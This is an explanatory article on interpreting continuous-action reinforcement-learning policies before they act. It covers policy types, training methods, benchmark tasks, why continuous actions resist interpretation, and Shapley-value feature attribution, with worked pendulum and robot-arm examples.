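# Interpreting continuous-action reinforcement-learning policies before they act

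## What a continuous-action policy is, and what "before execution" can mean

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by acting. At each step the agent observes its surroundings, takes an action, and receives a number, the reward, that scores the outcome. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the function that maps observations to actions, to maximize the total reward. A policy for a board game picks a move from a list, while a policy for a robot arm, a rocket engine or an insulin pump outputs one or more real numbers within fixed limits, such as a torque, a thrust or a dose. Such an output is called a continuous action, and the policy that produces it is usually a neural network with learned weights.

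Anyone who lets such a network control a machine would like to know something about those numbers before the machine acts on them. A-priori analysis means any statement about a policy's actions, or their effects, made before the actions are executed. These statements vary greatly in strength, and a small example helps distinguish them.

### The control loop

A pendulum with a motor is one of the smallest control problems. The standard version is *Pendulum*, from Gymnasium, a public library of simulated test tasks. The pendulum starts at a random angle with a little random spin, and the policy has to swing it upright and hold it there. The policy's action is a single torque τ between -2 and 2 newton metres. The state, meaning the variables that describe the system at one moment, consists of the angle θ (zero when upright) and the angular velocity ω. The policy receives the state as cos θ,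 sin θ and ω.

At every step the policy reads those numbers and outputs a torque. The simulator applies the torque, works out the angle and velocity a moment later, and returns the reward

r = -(θ² + 0.1 ω² + 0.001 τ²).

The new angle and velocity are the input to the next step, and the episode stops after 200 steps. The best possible reward is zero, when the pendulum is upright and still and the motor applies no torque. A pendulum hanging straight down at rest gets -π², or about -9.87. Full torque lowers the reward by only 0.004 per step, so a policy has almost no incentive to use less torque.

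The policy and the pendulum form a closed loop because each action changes the state the policy responds to next. A torque that looks poor now may prove useful twenty steps later, when the pendulum has picked up enough swing. Training therefore aims to maximize the return, the sum of present and future rewards, usually with later rewards weighted somewhat less.

### Deterministic and Gaussian policies

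A deterministic policy gives one action for each state, a = μ(s). A stochastic policy gives a probability distribution over actions, and the agent draws an action from it. For continuous actions, the distribution is usually a Gaussian (bell curve), with a mean and a standard deviation for each number in the action. If the mean torque in some state is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.2, about two-thirds of draws fall between 0.3 and 0.7.

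A bell curve has no ends, but a motor has limits. The simplest remedy is to clip: any torque above 2 becomes 2, and any torque below -2 becomes -2. This clipping is called saturation. A smoother remedy passes the number through tanh, an S-shaped function that squeezes every real number into the range from -1 to 1. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) writes the policy of one popular training method, soft actor-critic, in this form:

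a = tanh(μ(s) + σ(s) ξ),

where μ is the mean, σ the spread and ξ random noise from a standard Gaussian. Close to its ends tanh is almost flat. With the result doubled to fit the pendulum's range, raw outputs of 3 and 5 turn into torques of 1.990 and 1.9998. With either remedy, quite different computations inside the network can end in practically the same torque, and an observer who sees only the torque cannot tell how far past the limit the network was pushing.

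Many Gaussian policies stop acting randomly after training. In *Soft Actor-Critic*, Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) dropped the noise for evaluation and ran the mean action. On a simulated four-legged robot, this generally earned a higher return than sampling, although they point out that the mean need not be the action with the best return. So a claim about a Gaussian policy has to specify whether the machine will run the mean or sample. Running the mean makes the policy effectively deterministic, whereas with sampling we can know only the probabilities of its actions in advance.

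### The critic, and four ways of training

Most of these policies learn alongside a second network, the critic. The critic is a value function, a learned estimate of the total future reward from either a state, V(s), or a state and an action, Q(s, a). If there were only a few possible actions, the agent could use the critic alone, scoring every action and taking the best. Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015) explain in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* why this fails for continuous actions. An arm with seven joints and only three settings per joint already has 3⁷ = 2,187 possible actions, and finer settings multiply the number further. Searching a continuous range of actions for the critic's maximum at every step is too slow to be practical with large networks.

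They solve this by having a separate network, the actor, output the action directly. During training, the algorithm uses the critic to estimate which direction of small change in the action would raise the estimated return, then adjusts the actor's weights to move the action in that direction. The actor is the policy, and after training it produces actions without the critic.

Four training methods recur in work on interpreting these policies:

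- DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) is the method of Lillicrap and colleagues: it trains a deterministic actor against a critic Q(s, a), with random noise on the actions during training and none during testing.
- TD3 (twin delayed DDPG), which Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, introduced, keeps the deterministic actor but trains two critics and learns from the lower estimate, updates the actor less often, and smooths the critics' targets with a little noise.
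- SAC (soft actor-critic), from Haarnoja and colleagues, trains a Gaussian policy to earn a high return while acting as randomly as it can afford to.
- PPO (proximal policy optimization), from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, trains a policy, Gaussian in their continuous tasks, with an objective that removes the incentive to change it too far in one update.

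PPO also involves "clipping", but of a ratio between new and old action probabilities during training. It has nothing to do with saturation.

The evidence is against relying on the critic to forecast what an action will lead to. Fujimoto and colleagues tested DDPG's critic on two simulated legged robots by comparing its average estimate over 10,000 states with the returns from 1,000 episodes under the same policy, and found that it clearly overestimated. Lillicrap and colleagues had found their critic accurate on simple tasks and worse on hard ones, where the policies often performed well anyway. A policy can therefore act well even when the critic that trained it estimates returns poorly, and a high score for an action is weak evidence that the action is safe.

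### The recurring test tasks

Besides the pendulum, four simulated bodies from the same library turn up again and again.

- Gymnasium's *Lunar Lander*, in its continuous version, has two throttle settings between -1 and 1 and eight state variables; the craft must come down on a pad without crashing.
- Gymnasium's *Bipedal Walker* has four motor speeds between -1 and 1, for the hips and knees, and 24 observations, ten of them from a rangefinder; the robot must walk over slightly uneven ground.
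- Gymnasium's *Half Cheetah* is a flat, two-legged runner with six joint torques between -1 and 1 and 17 observations; faster forward running earns more reward.
- Gymnasium's *Humanoid* has 17 joint torques between -0.4 and 0.4 and 348 observations; the figure must walk forward as fast as it can without falling.

In Lunar Lander, the physical effect of an action is not proportional to the number the policy outputs. The main engine stays off for any setting below zero, so -0.9 and -0.1 have the same effect. At zero the engine jumps to half power, then rises to full power at 1. The side boosters do nothing between -0.5 and 0.5. The task's documentation cites a result from control theory that it is optimal to fire the engine at full throttle or not at all, so an action at its limit is not by itself a sign of trouble.

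The tasks also differ in what they count as failure. The lander loses 100 points for crashing, and the walker loses 100 for falling. A Humanoid episode ends by default when the torso's height leaves the range from 1 to 2. Half Cheetah episodes never end early, and pendulum episodes always last 200 steps. Anyone who wants to predict "unsafe" behaviour in these last two tasks has to define it.

### Action chunks and vision-language-action models

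Larger robots increasingly run on a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. Many of these models output an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions, all at once. In the notation of *Beyond Imitation* (2026), the policy takes the last H observations and the instruction and returns the next h actions. An analyst can therefore examine all h actions before the robot carries out the first, but the policy has to choose the later ones without observing the results of the earlier ones. Many VLAs learn by imitation, in which training reduces the difference between the predicted chunk and the one in a human expert's demonstration, without using a reward. *VLAW* (2026) describes large-scale training followed by this kind of fine-tuning as a common approach. Some groups then improve the model with reinforcement learning,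 using PPO or a related method called GRPO, though mostly in simulation because these methods need many trial runs. *Vision Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same sequence of imitation followed by reinforcement learning for robot policies in general. A VLA trained only by imitation is not, strictly speaking, a reinforcement-learning policy, and it has no critic. But it is still a function from observations to real numbers, so methods that examine the function itself apply to it equally well.

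### Three meanings of "before execution"

Suppose somebody writes a policy for the pendulum by hand:

τ = -8 sin θ - 2ω, clipped to the range from -2 to 2.

*Before deployment*, nobody knows which states the pendulum will pass through, so a useful statement has to cover a whole set of them. For example, in every state where sin θ lies between -0.1 and 0.1 and ω between -0.5 and 0.5, the torque cannot exceed 0.8 + 1.0 = 1.8 in either direction, so the policy never saturates there. The formula also ignores cos θ, so it gives the same torque to a motionless pendulum leaning slightly from upright and to one hanging almost straight down on the same side. Someone who tested only nearly upright states would not notice this. These checks take a line of arithmetic for a two-term formula, but a network of several layers requires special methods and sometimes a lot of computing.

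*One step ahead*, the state is known and the motor has not yet moved. If sin θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.5, the formula gives -2.6, which is clipped to -2. Running any deterministic policy on a known state, even a deep network, likewise returns the exact number that the motor is about to receive, usually within milliseconds. This requires the analyst to feed in everything the policy uses, which in some designs includes the previous action. An interpretation method that only forecasts the next action of such a policy therefore provides nothing beyond what running the policy already gives.

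*During a run*, part of the episode has already happened, and the task is to predict whether the rest will go wrong. If the torque has sat at -2 for ten steps and ω is still growing in the opposite direction, the motor is probably too weak to stop the rotation. A forecast from such signs can miss a failure or raise a false alarm, and its usefulness also depends on how much time it leaves to intervene.

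Authors do not always keep these meanings separate. *SALSA-RL* (Li and Maulik, 2026) calls for "a-priori assessments of agent behavior" and offers both a map of regular and risky regions, which describes many states, and a prediction of whether the action will grow at the next step.

In explainable reinforcement learning, the field that tries to make these agents understandable, "post-hoc" means after training, not after acting, so a post-hoc explanation can come before the action it explains. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026), which reviews more than 250 papers, uses "post-hoc" for explanations generated after the learning phase and "intrinsic" for policies that are readable by design, such as a set of rules.

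The next action of a deterministic policy can be found by running the network on the current state. It is harder to explain why the network outputs -2 rather than -1, to determine what the policy does in states nobody has tried, and to predict how the pendulum will move after the torque is applied. Saulières sorts explanations by whether they address a single action, a sequence of steps or the policy as a whole. Even an explanation of a single action has to identify what in the input or inside the network produced it. To predict the pendulum's motion, an analyst needs a model of the machine or a record of earlier runs in addition to the policy. For example, Gymnasium lets the user change the strength of gravity, which is not among the three numbers the policy takes as input. In the same state, the network outputs the same torque under any gravity, but the pendulum moves differently.

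## Why actions are harder to interpret than states or values

A reader who knows nothing about the policy can still picture a pendulum at an angle of 0.2 radians and see that an estimated return of -150 is better than one of -300. A torque of -1.3 is less informative by itself, because it may steady the pendulum or knock it over, depending on the pendulum's angle and speed.

*Feature-Based Interpretable Reinforcement Learning based on State-Transition Models* (2021) presents an early version of this argument. It argues that a single action often has little impact, that the sequence of actions sometimes matters more, and that methods focused on single actions will be inadequate when actions are continuous. The wider claim that continuous actions are harder to interpret than states or values rests on several separate reasons, which do not all apply to the same policies.

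### Zero probability and the missing alternative

When the actions form a list, a stochastic policy gives each one a probability, such as left 70%, right 20%, wait 10%. We can then explain what in the state raised the probability of "left" to 70%. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025) explain behaviour this way in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, but note that the approach does not work for continuous actions, because any particular action generally has probability zero. For example, if a torque is drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.2 newton metres, the probability that it falls between 0.49 and 0.51 is about 4%, the probability that it falls between 0.499 and 0.501 is about 0.4%, and the probability that it is exactly 0.5 is zero. The probability density at 0.5 is about 2, but a density is not a probability, and its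 value depends on the units. It would be a thousand times smaller if the torque were measured in millinewton metres.

One proposed solution is to explain the mean action, for example how the pendulum's angular velocity influences the expected torque. This assumes that actions follow a Gaussian with a fixed spread. In soft actor-critic the spread depends on the state, so the explanation would give no credit to an input that only makes the actions more variable. The proposal also includes no worked example of the continuous version, because that would require estimates of how often the policy visits each state.

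The zero-probability problem does not arise for a deterministic policy, which gives one action probability 1, or at the limits of a clipped policy. If the policy has a mean of 1.8 and a standard deviation of 0.2, about 16% of draws exceed the pendulum's limit of 2, and clipping sets them all to exactly 2.

Even with a deterministic policy, it is hard to compare a continuous action with its alternatives. People who ask why an agent did something usually have an alternative in mind, and Saulières gives the standard form of the question as why the agent performs action a rather than a'. With a list of actions, an analyst can look up the critic's score for each alternative. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026) notes that continuous actions rule out such an exhaustive enumeration, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that cutting the range into steps soon produces too many combinations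 to list. Most of these alternatives are also uninteresting, such as sending a motor 0.51 instead of 0.50.

To explain a continuous action, the analyst has to choose another action to compare it with, and the explanation depends on that choice. For example, under the handwritten pendulum policy τ = -8 sin θ - 2ω, a pendulum with sin θ = 0.1 and ω = 0.3 gets a torque of -1.4. The torque is -1.4 rather than 0 because the pendulum is both leaning and moving. A motionless pendulum at the same angle would get -0.8, so if the analyst compares -1.4 with that value instead, the explanation is only that the pendulum is moving.

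One family of methods explains why an agent didn't choose an action a' by finding a state close to the real one in which it would have. Saulières found only five such works. For a continuous policy, almost any small change in the state changes the action slightly, so someone has to decide how large a change counts as a different action.

Comparing whole sequences of actions raises the same issue. *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (Dong, Zhang and Feng, 2025) describes earlier work by Tsirtsis and colleagues that looks for a better sequence differing in at most k actions. Counting changed actions makes sense when two actions can only be the same or different. With insulin doses, adjusting fifty by a thousandth of a unit would count as fifty changes, while doubling one would count as a single change. Dong and colleagues measure the distance between the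 two sequences instead.

### Different actions, same motion

Most machines take several control inputs at once, and the inputs interact. Suppose two thrusters push a craft in the same direction, each with a setting between 0 and 1, and only the sum of the settings affects the motion. The actions (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 0) both sum to 1, so they produce the same trajectory from the same starting state. Someone who watches only the craft's motion cannot tell whether the policy splits the thrust or uses a single thruster.

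The distance between two actions also doesn't show how much their effects differ. The actions (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 0) are about 0.71 apart in straight-line distance, but they move the craft identically. The action (0.6, 0.6) is only 0.14 away from (0.5, 0.5), but it pushes 20% harder. Explaining each thruster separately has a similar weakness, because it may explain in detail why the left thruster is at 1 when the split between the two thrusters is an accident of training.

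The split between thrusters can still matter. If the right thruster fails, the craft loses half its thrust under (0.5, 0.5) and none under (1, 0). If fuel use rises with the square of the setting, (1, 0) burns twice as much fuel as (0.5, 0.5). So the two actions are equivalent only in how they move the craft, and only while both thrusters work.

Lunar Lander has a milder version of this redundancy, because its main engine stays off for every setting below zero. Li and Maulik add that several strategies can land the craft using very different sequences of thrust and rotation. They treat this as a reason to study actions, since the trajectory alone would not show the difference.

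### Similar actions, different outcomes

The opposite case is more worrying for safety. Take a system with one state variable x that should stay near zero, and write x' for its value one step later:

x' = 1.2x + a.

Without any action, x grows by 20% per step. Compare a strong policy, a = -0.25x, with a weak one, a = -0.15x. At x = 1 they output -0.25 and -0.15, a difference of 0.1. Substituting each policy into the equation gives x' = 0.95x for the strong policy and x' = 1.05x for the weak one, so starting from x = 1:

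| Step | x under the strong policy | x under the weak policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 1.63 |
| 33 | 0.18 | 5.00 |
| 50 | 0.08 | 11.5 |

Whether a policy brings x close to zero depends on which side of a = -0.2x it falls on, not on the size of its difference from another policy. The stronger policy a = -0.35x also differs from a = -0.25x by 0.1 at x = 1, and both bring x close to zero. The threshold comes from the 1.2 in the system's equation, so someone who had only the two policies could not find it.

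The effect of a single action also depends on context. The action -0.2 keeps x at 1 if it starts there, but reduces x from 0.5 to 0.4 and lets x grow from 2 to 2.2. An engineer can always read x = 2 as "too far out", but must know both x and the equation to judge whether -0.2 is a good action.

This matters for surrogates, which are simpler models that imitate a trained policy. A surrogate may match every action to within 0.1 and still fail where the original succeeds. *ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) therefore guards against small errors that build up as the surrogate runs.

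### The case for actions as the easier target

Actions usually have fewer dimensions than observations, as in Humanoid and Bipedal Walker, and a vision-language-action model's observations include entire camera images. Actions also have known limits, and the controller can log each action exactly. Li and Maulik argue that in many physical systems, actions are often the only fully observable signals, while the state may be difficult or impractical to measure. A state variable such as a pendulum's angle has a physical meaning, but that is little help when nobody can measure the variable or when the input is an image.

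Knowing the limits on actions is not enough to tell whether an action is safe. If the actions in the example above must stay between -1 and 1, no permitted action can bring x back once it exceeds 5, because even an action of -1 only holds x at 5 (1.2 × 5 - 1 = 5). Under the weak policy, x passes 5 at step 33, when the action is about -0.75, well inside the limits. A monitor that checked only for saturation would raise the alarm too late.

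Unlike discrete actions such as "left" and "wait", continuous actions such as torques can also be averaged to give another action. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) averages the policy's output over many states to work out what each input contributed, and notes that the calculation is invalid for discrete actions. Averages can mislead, though. If a policy steers left of an obstacle in some states and right of it in others, the average action steers straight into it.

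### Why explaining a value does not explain behaviour

The same paper contains the best argument against turning to values because they look simpler. It uses a two-by-two grid with the goal beyond the upper row. Each move subtracts 1 from the total reward, and reaching the goal adds 10. The best move from every square is north, which gives a total of 8 from the lower squares and 9 from the upper ones.

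Beechey and colleagues ask what the row contributes to the estimated return of 8 in a lower square. An observer who knows nothing about the agent's position would predict the average, 8.5, and would lower the prediction to 8 on learning that the agent is in the lower row. A standard rule from game theory for dividing credit among inputs therefore gives the row a credit of -0.5. But the agent goes north and earns 8 whether or not it sees the row, so the row affects only the prediction.

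Values can also hide a real influence. In the second example, an agent plays noughts and crosses perfectly against a perfect opponent, so every game ends in a draw and the value of every position is zero. All nine squares then get zero credit, even in a position where two of the opponent's marks force the agent to block.

The argument also applies to continuous actions, although both examples use discrete moves. The handwritten pendulum policy outputs a torque of -2, its limit, across a wide range of states, while the expected return differs between those states. An explanation of the value would give credit to small changes in angle and speed that do not change the torque.

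The information that explains an agent's action may differ from the information that explains its outcome or helps predict it. In their 2025 paper, Beechey and colleagues describe a self-driving car that follows road signs and comes to a junction where left and right lead to the destination by routes of equal length. The sign's arrow explains the turn but has no effect on the distance travelled. The sign also shows the remaining distance, which the car ignores but an onlooker could use to predict the rest of the trip. Beechey and colleagues therefore treat behaviour, outcomes and predictions as separate things to explain. A value estimate is a prediction, so it can't replace an explanation of the action, even though it is easier to read.

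### What the surveys count

Surveys of explainable reinforcement learning disagree about whether actions should be a separate category. Saulières counts 176 works on whole policies, 90 on single actions and 13 on sequences of interactions. The boundary between policy and action explanations is partly conventional, since methods that turn a policy into rules or a tree count as policy-level even though they also explain each action. Saulières attributes the neglect of sequences to the influence of work on classifiers, which explains either one decision or the whole model. This neglect is a particular problem for continuous control, where the effect of an action may appear only after many steps.

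*A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Qing, Liu and colleagues, 2022) groups methods by whether they explain the agent's model, the reward, the state or the task, with no separate category for actions. It criticizes an earlier scheme by Milani and colleagues, which divides methods into feature importance, the learning process and policy-level behaviour, because a policy written as a program fits two of those categories. *Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL)* (Bekkemoen, 2023) reviews 189 studies and sorts them mainly by whether the explanation comes from an agent that is readable in itself, a component built in to explain it, or analysis afterwards.

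None of these classifications separates discrete from continuous actions, so they don't show how much of the field assumes discrete actions, but indirect evidence suggests a large share. Of Saulières's 90 action-level works, 32 produce saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a decision. Most saliency experiments used Atari games, where the agent picks from a fixed set of joystick moves. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues say that much of the field targets discrete actions, and list six tree or rule methods with that restriction. Dong and colleagues say the same of work on counterfactuals, and found no existing continuous-action method to compare with theirs.

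Definitions are weaker evidence, because a survey may adopt the textbook definition and still cover continuous control. *Reconstructing Actions To Explain Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) assumes a finite set of actions, and so does Bekkemoen's background section. One exception, described by Saulières, is work by Yu and colleagues that extends causal explanations to continuous actions and applies them to Lunar Lander.

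### Where the claim holds

Actions are harder to interpret than states for machines like the pendulum, whose state consists of a few measurable quantities. This difference shrinks or reverses when the policy works from hundreds of observations or from camera images. Actions are harder to interpret than values only in the sense that two torques are harder to rank than two values.

The zero probability of any exact action is an obstacle for policies that sample their actions, but many policies use the mean action after training and avoid the problem. Redundancy matters on machines where several combinations of outputs produce the same motion. Every continuous policy lacks an obvious alternative action for comparison, though an analyst can specify one. The effect of an action also depends on the machine, which is harder to get around because an analyst cannot tell from the policy alone whether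 a difference of 0.1 in an action is harmless or decisive.

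## Crediting an action to its inputs with Shapley values

When a pendulum policy outputs a torque of -1.4, an engineer may want to know how much of it is due to the angle and how much to the speed. A popular way to divide the credit is the Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. The same rule gave the row of the two-by-two grid a credit of -0.5.

### Players, payoffs and orders

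The rule applies to any game in which players cooperate and every subset of players has a payoff. Beechey and colleagues give the example of a 100-member parliament in which parties A and B have 49 seats each, party C has 2, and a vote needs a simple majority. A group of parties has a payoff of 1 if it can pass a vote and 0 otherwise, so any two parties together have a payoff of 1 and a single party has a payoff of 0.

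To divide the credit, we add the parties one at a time and credit each with the change in payoff when it joins. The second party always raises the payoff from 0 to 1. Each party comes second in two of the six possible orders, so each gets an average credit of 1/3, even though C has only two seats.

For n players, the credit of player i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! (n - |C| - 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C ∪ {i}) - v(C) ],

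where v is the payoff and the sum runs over every subset C that excludes i. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the members of C arrive before i, and the second is what i adds on arrival.

Shapley proved that this is the only rule that satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the credits add up to the payoff of the full group minus the payoff of the empty group.
- Linearity: if the payoffs of a game are a weighted sum of the payoffs of two other games, its credits are the same weighted sum of their credits.
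- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every subset get the same credit.
- Nullity: a player who adds nothing to any subset gets zero.

Nullity has to be a separate requirement, although Beechey and colleagues describe it as a consequence of the other three. Splitting the total equally satisfies those three but still rewards a player who contributes nothing.

### Turning a policy into a game

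For a policy, the players are the state features, and the payoff of a subset is the action the policy would output given only those features. A neural network cannot run with inputs missing, so the analyst has to fill them in. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) describes three common ways to do this. The baseline approach sets each missing feature to a fixed reference value, such as zero. The marginal approach draws the missing features from recorded data, regardless of the values of the features in the subset, and averages the outputs. The conditional approach also averages, but draws only values that are consistent with the features in the subset. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, is a framework and software package for estimating the resulting credits. Its KernelSHAP algorithm uses the marginal approach and fits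 a weighted linear regression to a sample of subsets.

Since any exact continuous action generally has probability zero, Beechey and colleagues divide up the mean action μ(s) of a Gaussian policy instead. In their continuous policy game, the payoff of a subset C is

μ̃ₛ(C) = E[ μ(S) | S_C = s_C ].

The payoff for a set of features C is the policy's mean action, averaged over the visited states in which those features have their current values. This equals the current mean action when every feature is known, and the average over all visited states when none is. The credits add up to the first of these minus the second, so if a policy's average torque is 0.1 and its mean torque in the current state is -1.4, they add up to -1.5. If an action consists of several numbers, each number gets its own set of credits.

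A deterministic policy fits the same definition if treated as a Gaussian with zero spread. For other policies, the credits don't depend on the spread, so two policies with the same mean torque and standard deviations of 0.01 and 1 get identical credits. The game also covers only the current action, not later steps. Beechey and colleagues define a second game for the expected return, but leave a detailed treatment of its continuous version to future work.

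### Two inputs and a limit

Suppose the mean action is -2x - v, where x is position and v is velocity. The current state has x = 0.5 and v = 1, and the reference value of both features is zero. The table gives the payoff of each subset of features, first with no limit on the action and then with the action clipped at -1.

| Known features | No limit | Clipped at -1 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
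| x | -1 | -1 |
| v | -1 | -1 |
| x and v | -2 | -1 |

Without the limit, each feature changes the action by -1 in either order, so each gets a credit of -1. With clipping, whichever feature is added first changes the action by -1, and the other adds nothing. Each feature comes first in half the orders, so each gets a credit of -0.5, even though either one alone would cause the full action.

Without x, the action would stay at -1, so x's credit of -0.5 doesn't measure how much the action would change if x were removed. An unclipped policy, -x - 0.5v, outputs the same -1 in this state and has the same two credits, but its action would halve if the position sensor dropped to zero. The two policies can be told apart by their payoff tables but not by their credits.

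Gradient-based methods do worse here because they measure how much the output responds to a tiny change in an input, and at a clipped action that response is zero for both features. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives a smooth example in which a feature raises the output by 0.993 but the slope at the end is only 0.034, so gradient methods report the feature as nearly irrelevant. *Do Explanations Explain?* (2022) tests a similar case on images, where either of two patches is sufficient for the model's output. It treats crediting both patches as desirable, and finds that a method that searches for the smallest sufficient region tends to pick only one. By that standard the even split is reasonable, as long as readers don't take it as the effect of removing one input.

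The choice of reference can change the result completely. If the machine normally moves at v = 1 and the analyst uses that as the reference velocity, then without the limit the credits become -1 for x and 0 for v. With the limit, every subset has a payoff of -1, so both credits are zero and don't explain why the motor is at its limit. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) found something similar when applying SHAP to agents playing the maze game *Ms. Pac-Man*. One agent took the same action throughout the recorded games, and its credits were negligible for every feature.

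Zero is often a poor reference value. Chen and colleagues describe a model that takes a person's sex as an input. For the same man, this input gets a credit of 0 if men are coded as 0, and -10 if men are coded as 1. In the pendulum task, a reference of zero for both cos θ and sin θ does not correspond to any angle, because their squares must add up to 1.

### The dispute over missing inputs

Marginal sampling can also produce impossible states, for example by combining cos θ from one moment with sin θ from another. Beechey and colleagues objected in 2023 that earlier applications of SHAP to reinforcement learning had implicitly assumed independent features. They prefer the conditional approach, which samples only from states the policy visits.

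The conditional approach has a different drawback, which is that it can credit an input the policy ignores. In their own example, a car that follows road signs passes two signs, one pointing right with 10 miles to go and one pointing left with 2 miles to go. The car reads only the arrow, but each distance appears with only one arrow, so knowing either is enough to predict the turn. For the right turn at the first sign, the conditional approach gives the arrow and the distance a credit of 0.25 each, while the marginal approach gives the arrow 0.5 and the distance nothing.

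Sundararajan and Najmi (*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, 2019) criticize methods that give credit to features the model never uses. They also argue that Shapley's uniqueness proof is meaningless in practice, because the many ways of setting up the game give very different results. Beechey and colleagues reply that neural networks tend to use every input to some degree, so truly irrelevant features are rare. They also argue that a policy's output in an impossible state cannot be interpreted.

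The better choice depends on the purpose. Conditional credits are unsuitable for predicting how the car would react to a broken distance display, because the car would turn exactly as before. They are more suitable for finding out which measurements carry the information behind an action in normal operation.

### A robot arm and a lever

*Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation* (Remman, Strümke and Lekkas, 2021) describes an early experiment on a physical robot that shows how much this choice can matter. A DDPG policy learned to move a lever to a target angle with an OpenMANIPULATOR-X, a small robot arm with a gripper. The policy had eight inputs: three joint angles, the gripper's opening, the horizontal and vertical distances from the gripper to the lever, the lever's angle and the target angle. Three of its four outputs moved the shoulder, elbow and wrist.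 The fourth opened the gripper if it was zero or above and closed it if negative.

They trained the policy in two simulators and then ran 15 test episodes on the real arm. From these they chose three moments to explain, one each of the arm pushing, grasping and pulling the lever. They took the values for missing inputs from the episodes without these moments.

Remman and colleagues compared KernelSHAP with causal SHAP, a variant from Heskes and colleagues that accounts for how one input affects another. In causal SHAP, the analyst first orders the inputs from cause to effect. They put the target angle first, then the joint angles, then the gripper's opening and its distances to the lever, and the lever's angle last. When the algorithm fixes a joint angle, it also adjusts the inputs that depend on it, so the joint gets credit for its indirect effects. KernelSHAP counts only each input's direct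 effect on the network.

KernelSHAP generally gave more credit to the distances, while causal SHAP gave more to the joint angles. In the pulling moment, the two distances received more than half of KernelSHAP's total absolute credit for three of the four outputs. The largest disagreement about the lever's angle came in the grasping moment, when causal SHAP gave that angle the least credit of any input. Remman and colleagues found this curious, since the arm needs information about the lever's position to grasp it. They suggest that causal SHAP had passed some of the angle's credit to inputs higher in the ranking.

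The methods give different results because the inputs overlap. Both the joint angles and the distances contain information about the arm's position, so the network can get it from either. Causal SHAP favours the joints because the researchers ranked them higher, without deriving that ranking from the policy. The software also required the researchers to include some links they knew were doubtful or wrong, such as an effect of the joint angles on the gripper's opening.

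Remman and colleagues conclude that causal explanations can agree better with human intuition, and argue that a controller needs to know the positions of the joints it moves. They did not test this by asking users or by disturbing an input and checking whether the action changed as the credits suggested. Another weakness is that the gripper's credits explain the size of an output when only its sign matters. The gripper closes the same way at -0.9 and -0.1, but the credits add up to different totals.

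### Cheaper approximations

An exact calculation for n inputs requires the payoff of all 2ⁿ subsets. The pendulum's three inputs have 8 subsets and the robot arm's eight have 256, but Bipedal Walker's 24 have almost 17 million and Humanoid's 348 have more than 10¹⁰⁴. Each conditional payoff is also an average over many states.

*Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) presents FastSVERL, a method that trains neural networks to estimate the credits. To explain behaviour, a first network learns to predict the policy's action probabilities when some features are hidden. Partial information doesn't determine the exact probability, so the network learns the average, which is the payoff the game requires. A second network takes a complete state and outputs a credit for every feature. Training adjusts these credits so that their sum over randomly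 chosen subsets of features matches the payoff from the first network. A final correction spreads any remaining difference equally over the features. Once trained, the second network can estimate the credits for a new state in a single pass.

They checked the accuracy on a small version of the code-breaking game *Mastermind*, with eight features and 53 states, where exact answers are available. The mean squared error was below 0.01. An error of 0.01 would mean that estimates are typically off by about 0.1, which could matter when the credits are small.

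In larger versions with 24, 30 and 36 features, the first network took 1.1 to 1.3 million training updates and the second took 0.7 to 0.8 million. The number of updates barely grew, even though the number of states rose from at least 43 million to at least 280 billion. Nobody can compute the exact credits for games of this size, so the results show that training converges but don't establish whether the credits are right. A low training error for the second network means only that it agrees with the first.

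Beechey and Şimşek also tried replacing the first network with a single recorded state, chosen at random from those that match the known features. In the small game this halved the total training time and was as accurate as using exact payoffs.

Beechey and Şimşek's experiments all use discrete actions. They expect the method to adapt readily to continuous actions, and describe continuous states as the harder problem. Continuous states undermine the single-state shortcut because, if x is a real number, the records will almost never contain another state with exactly the same x. The only match is usually the current state, so every subset with at least one feature has the full action as its payoff, and all the features get equal credit whatever the policy does. They suggest learning a model of the states the policy visits, which could fill the gaps between recorded states but would add another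 source of error.

### Using the credits before an action

Shapley credits are a form of a-priori analysis because an analyst who has the policy and a way to fill in missing inputs can calculate them for any hypothetical state without executing an action. They could show, for example, that a landing policy relies heavily on a sensor known to be unreliable. They do not show how the network computes the action. Finding that out requires changing the network's internal features and observing the effect.

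Each set of credits describes only one state, and averaging them with their signs over many states does not give a useful summary. Beechey and colleagues prove that for action probabilities, every feature's conditional credit averages exactly zero over the states the policy visits. The same reasoning applies to mean actions, because credits measure departures from the policy's average, which cancel out. Qian and colleagues avoid the cancellation by averaging the credits' absolute values. This ranks the features by influence, but a feature with a low average may still determine the action in a rare emergency.

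The credits also don't show whether an action is safe. In the earlier system x' = 1.2x + a, with a reference of zero, x gets all the credit under both policies. At x = 1 the credit is -0.25 for the strong policy and -0.15 for the weak one, which are the same numbers as the actions. We can't tell from them that only the strong policy brings x back towards zero.

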